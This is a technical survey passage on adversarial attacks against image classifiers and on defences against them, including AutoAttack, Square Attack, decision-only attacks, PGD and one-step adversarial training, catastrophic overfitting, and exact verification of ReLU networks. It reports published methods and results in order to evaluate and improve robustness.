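where the scores are those of the altered image. The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second falls until the target class wins by $\kappa$, which they normally set to zero. If the constant $c$ is too small, the image never crosses the boundary, and if it is too large, the search rushes across and ends up further away than necessary. They therefore tried 20 values of $c$ by binary search, with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each, which comes to 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target class. To keep pixels valid without a projection, they wrote each altered value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i+1)$, which always lies between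 0 and 1, and searched over $w_i$ instead.

Carlini and Wagner chose the second term after testing seven candidates. On MNIST with random target classes, the chosen term always succeeded, with an average perturbation length of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded but needed an average length of 4.35. Three candidates based on probability gaps or on the probability of the target class succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. They attribute these failures to probabilities that hardly change near the original image and then change very fast near the boundary. One of the gradients they measured grew by a factor of about half a million between the two, so no single $c$ could balance the two terms throughout the search.

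### AutoAttack: a fixed set of four attacks

With so many choices, a researcher testing a new defence could easily run a weak attack without realising it. Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the scale-free loss, run for 100 steps against each of nine target classes.
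- FAB, a search for the smallest change, also run for 100 steps against each of nine classes. Croce and Hein had introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Like DeepFool, it repeatedly treats the boundary between two classes as flat.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, run once with up to 5,000 queries. A query is one input sent to the network to obtain its output.

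An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four networks under each attack. The first network uses adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, the second is the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the third has very large scores, and the fourth has scores that jump instead of changing smoothly. All except the second classify CIFAR-10 images.

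| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Very large scores | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Jumping scores | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

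No attack was best on all four networks. FAB failed on every image for the network with jumping scores, where Square Attack did best. The targeted version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable in the full comparison. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the others fell 59 or more points behind on at least one network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. For 48 of them, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its result.

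This record helps explain why AutoAttack became the standard test. Its fixed settings also make results comparable and prevent a defence's inventor from weakening the attack, even by accident. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended networks and listed the best known accuracy for each beside the AutoAttack figure, since other attacks sometimes do better. In that paper, a program chooses which attacks to combine.

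Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its fixed budget misses some harmful perturbations. When they gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten random starts against the network with jumping scores, the network's accuracy under attack fell to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 18.50% in the table.

The test also takes a lot of computation. An image that withstands every attack takes 100 × (1 + 9 + 9) = 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images withstand every attack, those images alone require 9.5 million gradient steps, about the same number as in 190 passes through the 50,000 training images. Plain PGD may be enough for a first estimate. Using it with up to 1,000 steps per image, Doldo and colleagues came within one point of RobustBench's figures on four of five ImageNet networks, within three points on CIFAR-10,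 and within seven on CIFAR-100.

### Attacking through a substitute network

All these methods except Square Attack need gradients. A black-box attacker can compute them on a substitute network instead, without querying the target, and hope that the resulting perturbations also fool the target.

The choice of substitute network matters a great deal. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images with eight substitute networks, four of them adversarially trained, and tested them on sixteen larger targets. They limited the perturbation to 16/255, twice the usual limit for small images. Their attack replaces the usual gradient with an average of gradients at 20 points between a black image and the real image, and adds momentum. This makes the perturbation depend less on the details of one network.

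| Substitute | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained substitutes produced more damaging images against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so perturbations of those features transfer well. They also emphasise that the lowest figure is for adversarially trained networks attacking each other. That comparison across columns is less reliable because the percentages include images that the target would have got wrong without any attack, and adversarially trained networks usually make more such mistakes. The comparison within each column avoids this problem because the targets are the same.

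### Estimating gradients from queries

If the target returns its class scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes and watching the loss. The direct method changes one input value at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a change of 1 in value $i$ alone. A CIFAR-10 image would need 6,144 queries for one gradient, and a 100-step attack more than 600,000.

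Practical attacks need far fewer queries because they change many pixel values at once. They add random noise patterns to the image, measure how much each pattern raises the loss, and average the patterns, weighted by those amounts, to get a rough estimate of the gradient. Coarse patterns, which change whole blocks of pixels together, reduce the number of queries further.

### Random search: Square Attack

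Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped gradients altogether. They relied on the observation that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually move almost every value by the full ε, which leaves the attacker to choose only between plus and minus. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and in each stripe shift red, green and blue by +ε or −ε at random.
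2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply it to the whole square.
3. Query the network. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on, and stop when the prediction is wrong.

On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 if the search uses its full 10,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because many image networks begin with small square filters that slide across the picture, and a square completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. An experiment on one ImageNet network supported this choice. The attack needed 73 queries on average when it applied a single colour shift to each square, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels independently.

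The table compares the method with Bandits, which estimates gradients, and SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient block by block. It shows the average number of queries per successful attack on three ordinary ImageNet networks with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 |
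| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of the images. On VGG-16 it needed a median of one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network at least half the time.

Attacks need far more queries against networks trained to resist them. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with up to 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries per image, and measured a robust accuracy of 88.25%. The best white-box attack on record had brought it down to 88.13%.

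Random search works clearly better than gradient-based search where gradients are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry's MNIST network under an ℓ2 limit of 2, instead of the ℓ∞ limit it was trained for. The network's robust accuracy was 59.8% against PGD with 100 restarts but only 16.7% against one run of Square Attack, which uses random search.

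### When the attacker sees only the label

Some systems return only the predicted class, so an attacker can't tell whether a small change has helped until the image crosses a decision boundary and the label changes. Decision-only attacks usually start with a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, then move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump, for example, repeatedly halves the gap between the two images to locate the boundary. It then queries slightly altered copies of the boundary point, uses their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, takes a step based on that estimate, and returns to the boundary.

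Decision-only attacks can fool a network with a few hundred queries, but not with a small perturbation. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) gave several of these attacks about 500 queries per image on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. The ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump fooled the network every time, but its largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.361, or 92/255. GeoDA, the best of the older attacks, averaged 0.180.

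Chistyakova and Pautov's own method averaged 0.153 and comes with a proof that it succeeds under certain conditions. It combines a substitute network with a shrinking search region:

1. Take 299 images similar to the one under attack, add that image itself, and query the target for all 300 labels.
2. Train a small substitute network to reproduce these labels.
3. Find an adversarial example for the substitute with a few gradient steps, and try it on the target. Stop if it works.
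4. If it fails, add it to the training images with the target's label. Shrink the search region to a neighbourhood of this failed example, with a radius of $t$ times its distance from the previous one, where $t$ is slightly below 1. Then return to step 2.

The proof uses the fact that the substitute must classify each failed example as the target does, with some confidence. Suppose half the substitute's lead for the right answer is always more than $m$, and its scores change at a rate of at most $\gamma$. Then its prediction cannot change very close to a failed example. But the proof also assumes that step 3 always finds an adversarial example for the substitute, and the region eventually becomes too small to contain one. The only way to avoid the contradiction is for some example to have worked on the target before then. With an initial radius $r$, this happens by round $n-1$, where $n$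 is large enough that

$$t^{\,n-1}\le\frac{m}{r\gamma}.$$

The theorem depends mostly on the requirement that step 3 always succeeds, although Chistyakova and Pautov call the assumptions mild. If the target has no adversarial example within the initial limit, the conclusion is false, so at least one assumption must fail. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the search will find a harmful perturbation whenever one exists.

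The bound can also be large. In the experiments $t$ was 0.99, so if $r\gamma$ is 100 times $m$, the proof allows about 460 rounds, but a budget of 500 queries leaves at most 200 after the first training set. The method still fooled the target on all 100 test images in every setting tested, but its perturbations were large. On ImageNet they averaged 0.122 to 0.165, about four to five times the usual limit of 8/255, and on CIFAR-10 they averaged about one and a half to two times that limit.

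## Training a network on the perturbations the search finds

In adversarial training, the network learns from the perturbed images that an attack finds, with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as choosing the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Problems of this form have been traced back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. They belong to robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that remain acceptable for every value an uncertain quantity might take, such as a beam design that can carry every load in a given range. Here the uncertain quantity is the perturbation.

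### One training step

Training repeats the following steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of images, often 128, and add a random perturbation within ε to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD on every image to raise its loss.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute their loss with the original labels, and take the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient and discard the perturbed images.

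Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a step, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

The attack on the cat photograph changed its scores from 4, 2 and 1 to 2.5, 3 and 1. The original photograph now has little effect on ordinary training, because a small increase in its "cat" score lowers the loss by only 0.16 times that increase. For the perturbed version, the loss falls by 0.65 times the increase, so training on it pushes the "cat" score up about four times as strongly.

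Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as a weight update does. Training with seven attack steps per update therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Danskin's theorem and its assumptions

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the attack would have found a different one for different weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, says when this is legitimate. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss at one image. If the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

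$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

A small change in the weights may also change which perturbation is worst, but a small shift away from a maximum can't raise the loss appreciably. The change in the worst-case loss therefore comes almost entirely from the direct effect of the weights, so a small step against the gradient with respect to the weights, computed at the worst perturbation, lowers the worst-case loss.

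Real networks break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. For example, most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so their gradient is undefined at zero. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because a unit's input will practically never be exactly zero during training.

A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the gradient at any of them still gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Suppose a model has two weights and two equally bad perturbations, and the loss has gradient (1, 3) at the first perturbation and (1, −1) at the second. A small step of size $h$ against the first gradient changes the first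 loss by $-10h$ and the second by $+2h$, so the worst-case loss rises. Mądry and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and infer that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for smooth functions but not for a maximum of several functions.

In this example, a step along (−1, 0), a direction that comes from mixing one quarter of the first gradient with three quarters of the second, would lower both losses. Latorre and colleagues propose a training method that looks for such mixtures, and they report that networks trained with it gain robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and they say current theory can't explain why.

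Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, also consider the assumption of a unique worst-case input too strong for most real situations. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties probably aren't, because the loss around an image has many maxima of similar height. A weight update of ordinary size could make a different one the highest.

The third problem is that PGD finds only approximate maximisers. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the loss is $\max(x',0)^2$ at the starting weight and the attacker may choose any $x'$ from −1 to 1. The worst input is $x'=1$. If the search stops where the loss is flat and zero, the gradient with respect to the weight is also zero, and training can't proceed.

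Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. This guarantee is much weaker because it covers progress only against perturbations near the ones the search found.

How much a poor search costs is easier to work out in simpler settings. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, study a related objective in which the attacker pays a penalty for large changes. If the loss is convex in the weights, then after $H$ updates the average weights $\bar\theta$ satisfy

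$$F(\bar\theta)-F(\theta^*)\le\frac{C}{\sqrt H}+\text{average shortfall of the search},$$

where $F$ is the worst-case objective, $\theta^*$ its best weights and $C$ a constant. More training shrinks the first term but does nothing for the second. Neural networks are not convex in their weights, though the paper expects the conclusion to hold near local minima.

Even with a perfect search, training may not converge if the classifier and the adversary take turns fully optimising against each other. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can fail to converge for a linear classifier, even though the game has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

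### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case, which Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, derive for both linear and logistic regression. Let the score be $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$ and the label $y$ be +1 or −1, so that the margin is $y f(x)$. The worst perturbation leaves a margin of

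$$y f(x)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Adversarial training is then ordinary training with every margin reduced by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the linear cat-and-dog classifier, this lowers a margin of 0.5 to −0.46.

Adversarial training changes which weights help a classifier. Suppose a pixel value is on average 0.01 above its midpoint for cats and 0.01 below it for dogs. A weight of size $|w|$ on that value adds $0.01|w|$ to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract $0.031|w|$ at ε = 8/255. An ordinary classifier gains from using thousands of such values, but an adversarially trained one does better without them. Such values are the simplest case of what Ilyas and colleagues call useful but non-robust features.

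If the attacker can reverse all the evidence in an input, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss ignores the input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that this happens to linear models once ε is large enough. They illustrate this with one weight $\theta$, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. Ordinary training makes $\theta$ more and more negative. With ε = 1.2, the attacker can change the input to anything from −0.2 to 2.2. The worst-case loss then rises whichever way $\theta$ moves from zero, so the best weight is zero, which gives every input the same score.

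The example also shows why adversarial training is harder to optimise. At $\theta=0$ the worst input switches from one end of the range to the other, and the gradient jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. Liu and colleagues show that such jumps can also occur in networks, and that they can be larger when ε is larger. They recommend starting with a small ε and raising it during training.

### What PGD training achieved on CIFAR-10

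On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a ResNet with layers ten times wider than usual, using ε = 8/255 and an attack of seven steps of 2/255 each. The table shows its accuracy on the 10,000 test images after three kinds of training.

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On one-step perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
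| On 7-step PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. The network was noticeably more accurate against the 7-step attack used in training than against the 20-step one, and attacks developed later reduced its accuracy below 45.8%.

Network size mattered more in PGD training than in ordinary training. Widening the layers raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points after ordinary training but by 7.9 points after PGD training, from 79.4% to 87.3%. The PGD-trained network's accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 43.7% to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues explain that the network has to separate whole neighbourhoods of images instead of single points, which requires a more complicated boundary. Their small networks learned to predict the same class for every image when trained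 against PGD, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. This result resembles the constant classifier of the linear case, except that a larger network could have done better under the same perturbation limit.

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it applied a threshold to the image. A pixel more than ε below the threshold gives an output of zero whatever the attacker does. Thresholding suits MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, but not colour photographs. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand but did not train it adversarially, simple PGD fooled it on every test image.

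### TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation

Later methods keep the search but change what the training minimises. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the best-known, TRADES, as adding a robustness regulariser to the loss. TRADES splits the objective into accuracy on the original image and stability around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

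Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they are equal. For the cat photograph and its perturbed version, the first term is 0.17 and the divergence is 0.54. With $\beta=1$ the loss is 0.71, compared with 1.05 under the objective of Mądry and colleagues. A larger $\beta$ makes the network's predictions more stable but reduces its clean accuracy.

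The label appears only in the first term. If the network gets a difficult image wrong, the second term penalizes it only for giving a different answer on nearby images. The search has to start from a random point because the divergence is at its minimum at the original image, where the gradient is zero.

Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second maximisation, over small changes $v$ to the weights:

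$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v\in V}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta+v,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The set $V$ limits the change in each layer to a small fraction of that layer's own size. After attacking the images, the training program temporarily moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low, which is meant to make robustness carry over better from training images to new ones.

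### Reusing gradients: free training

The attack takes up most of the computation in adversarial training, so many researchers have tried to make the search more efficient. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, noticed that a single backward pass can compute both the weight gradient needed for training and the image gradient needed for the attack.

Shafahi and colleagues train on each batch several times in a row. Each repetition updates the weights and moves the perturbation one step further, so the network changes while the attack is still in progress. They run through the data proportionally fewer times, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. They report that the method is 7 to 30 times as fast as other strong methods. They trained an ImageNet network in two days on four GPUs, and it kept 40% accuracy under PGD.

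### One-step training and label leaking

A simpler way to reduce computation is to replace PGD with one step of the fast gradient sign method, which takes two passes per update instead of eight. But the trained network can remain vulnerable to PGD. The network in the middle row of the CIFAR-10 table classified 95.1% of images correctly under the one-step attack, more than the 90.3% it got on unaltered images, but none under PGD.

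An attack that improves accuracy must be giving the network information. The attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry a trace of the label that the network can learn to detect, an effect called label leaking. Mądry and colleagues add that one-step attacks produce a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can easily overfit.

Their transfer experiments support this reading. They tested the same network on one-step perturbations computed from other networks. When the other network had also trained on one-step perturbations, accuracy was 92.2% to 93.6%, again above the clean figure. When it was an ordinary network, accuracy fell to between 53.7% and 64.5%. So the network had mainly learned to handle the one-step perturbations that networks like itself produce, and had not become robust even to one-step perturbations in general.

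One-step training does not always fail this way. Mądry and colleagues note that at smaller ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step produces a perturbation close to the one PGD would find. Even at 8/255, one-step training often works for a while before it collapses.

### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, while the network still resists the one-step attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measured 0.00% robust accuracy after one-step training without early stopping, compared with 50.48% after 10-step PGD training. *SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as more common in one-step training, which implies that multi-step training can also collapse.

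The one-step attack relies on a linear approximation of the loss. Training can lower the loss at the attack's endpoint by making it low throughout the allowed set, or by bending it so that it is low at the endpoint but high at other points in the set. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.2 at the original image, climbs to 3 at a distance of 4/255 and falls back to 0.1 at 8/255. The one-step attack skips the peak and lands where the loss is 0.1, while PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak in two steps. Once the loss has this shape around most images, the attack no longer produces difficult examples. Training then continues on what are in effect clean images, so it does not remove the peaks.

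Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse at much finer resolution. In three separate runs of one-step training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The table shows the network just before the collapse and 100 batches later, just after it.

| | Before | After |
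|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 0 means the two directions are unrelated. In measurements every 50 batches, the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, as expected if the bending of the loss causes the collapse. Weak multi-step attacks did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was fooling the network.

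Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average to the collapsed network, recomputing the one-step attack at each point. The training loss, measured under that attack, stayed within 7.5% of its level along the path, but PGD robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Since PGD found so many more harmful perturbations, the true worst-case loss must have risen sharply, so by this stage training was no longer minimising anything close to the min-max objective.

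### Keeping the cheap search honest

The first widely used remedy was a random start. Wong and colleagues got one-step training to work by adding random noise before the single step, and they suggested stopping early if PGD accuracy on a few training images collapsed. But the random start mostly postpones the problem. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*.

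Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. One early suggestion was that it makes the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with a modified form of PGD training and found no loss of robustness (50.64%, against 50.48% for the standard form), so they concluded that variety was not crucial. They argue instead that a random start shortens the perturbation on average, and a straight-line prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the plain one-step perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and a random start can lower their bound on the average length to 1.00. This fits a finding in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) that a single step of 4/255 avoided the collapse without a random start.

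*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start helps the network recover after a collapse has begun. In its experiments, a network trained with one-step attacks and no random start stayed robust if training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse appeared. Training with a random start but without switching to PGD failed after about 15,000 batches. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the random start is not essential if something else keeps the attack effective.

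Other remedies act on the cause more directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, which keeps the loss close to linear. Some methods start the attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. Others, like TRADES, penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a method that suppresses "abnormal" examples, whose perturbations lower the loss when the attack is meant to raise it. Another of Lin's methods perturbs the weights during training to break up shortcuts that give only apparent robustness.

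*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods with the same network and training schedule. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| One step, no remedy | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
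| One step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| One step, wider random start without clipping | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| One step, gradient alignment | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| One step, start from saved perturbations | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 |
| One step, penalty on output differences (NuAT) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |

The 37.3% for one-step training without a remedy does not reflect the collapse, because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods clearly surpass plain PGD training, which scored 44.3%, but they also average the network's weights during training. The best of them scored 0.4 points lower than PGD training with the same averaging and took less than half the time, which is still a very good result for such a weak search.

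It does not always carry over to harder data. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD training with averaged weights. LIET, which removes label information during training, scored 26.6%.

Pan tried to repair the network's weights instead of changing the attack. The training program keeps a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do, and resets the weights to this average when accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Without the reset, the underlying one-step method, which also penalises output differences, collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With it, none of four runs collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

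The reset must happen promptly, because the average eventually drifts too. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.94%. The reset also fails for plain one-step training, where the average collapses along with the weights.

Even a 10-step check can miss a failure. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high PGD accuracy on held-out images while its robustness on the test images disappeared. A similar failure seems to explain an odd benchmark result for ELLE, a one-step method that encourages the loss to stay locally linear. Its three runs averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 points. Those figures are consistent with two sound networks scoring about 47% under AutoAttack and a third scoring about 3%, though the third would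 still have scored about 37% under 50-step PGD.

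## How often the search misses the true worst case

Adversarial training and most robustness tests rely on an attack getting close to the worst-case loss. Researchers can check this on small networks, where an exact solver finds the true worst case. The solver also identifies images that were wrongly counted as robust because the attack missed an adversarial example.

### The restart experiment

The best-known evidence in favour of PGD is an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times per image from different starting points. In both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the runs ended at widely separated maxima with similar losses. The loss dipped along the straight line between any two maxima. If all these maxima are about equally high, it hardly matters which one an attack finds.

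Theory offers some support for gradient search, but only in a very restricted case. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that the search gets close to a local maximum, though not necessarily the highest one, in a reasonable number of steps. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer and random weights, as they are before training, with a small ℓ2 limit on the perturbation. The number of hidden units must also grow at least as fast as $d^{5/2}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 500 million units, before any constant factor.

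The restart experiment has the same limitation. A search climbs to a particular maximum only if it starts in the part of the allowed set that leads there. If that part is a fraction $p$ of the set, $n$ random restarts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 100,000 restarts, that probability is 37% when $p$ is one in 100,000 and 90% when $p$ is one in a million.

### A two-unit network that fools the search

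A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the attacker may choose any change δ between −1 and 1, and the margin is

$$1-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-\delta-0.5).$$

Gradient search lowers the margin from wherever it starts:

| Starting point | Share of starts | End of the search | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1/2 | δ = 1 | 0.5 |
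| Between −0.5 and 0 | 1/4 | Does not move | 1 |
| Below −0.5 | 1/4 | δ = −1 | −0.5 |

The prediction is wrong only at the end of the third row. In the middle range both units output zero, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Above 0 the gradient is accurate but leads away from the harmful change. Ten random restarts all miss that change with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%.

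A search is much more likely to miss the worst case if a harmful perturbation has to move several inputs in the right direction. Suppose the margin is 17.5 minus the sum of the reductions from twelve inputs, each of which can lower it by up to 1.5 at δ = −1 but by only 0.5 at δ = 1. The margin becomes negative only if the search starts below −0.5 for all twelve inputs, which happens once in about 17 million random starts. An experiment with 100,000 restarts would miss it with probability 99.4%. The final margins would cluster around 8.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, although the true minimum is −0.5. There is no reason to think that trained networks look like this, but a narrow cluster of results can't rule it out.

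### Finding the exact worst case

An exact solver does not depend on a lucky starting point. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. This works because a ReLU network is linear once we know which units are on, passing their input through, and which are off, giving zero. The method has four steps:

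1. For each unit, compute a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on its input over all allowed perturbations.
2. If $l\ge 0$, the unit is always on. If $u\le 0$, it is always off. Otherwise it is undecided.
3. Give each undecided unit a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and add the constraints below.
4. Have a solver look for an allowed perturbation that makes the margin negative.

For a unit with input $x$ and output $y$, the constraints are

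$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a).$$

Setting $a=0$ forces the output to be zero, and setting $a=1$ forces it to equal the input. Given enough time, the solver either returns a harmful perturbation or proves that there is none.

In the two-unit network, the input to the first unit ranges from −1 to 1 and the input to the second from −1.5 to 0.5, so each unit can be on or off, which gives four combinations. Both can't be on at once, because the first is on only when δ is above 0 and the second only when δ is below −0.5. The lowest margin is 0.5 with only the first unit on, 1 with both off, and −0.5 with only the second on, so the true minimum is −0.5.

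Verification is difficult because $k$ undecided units can have up to $2^k$ combinations of active and inactive states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed harmful perturbation is easy to check by running the network on the perturbed input, but no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly in every network where one exists. Such a method could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

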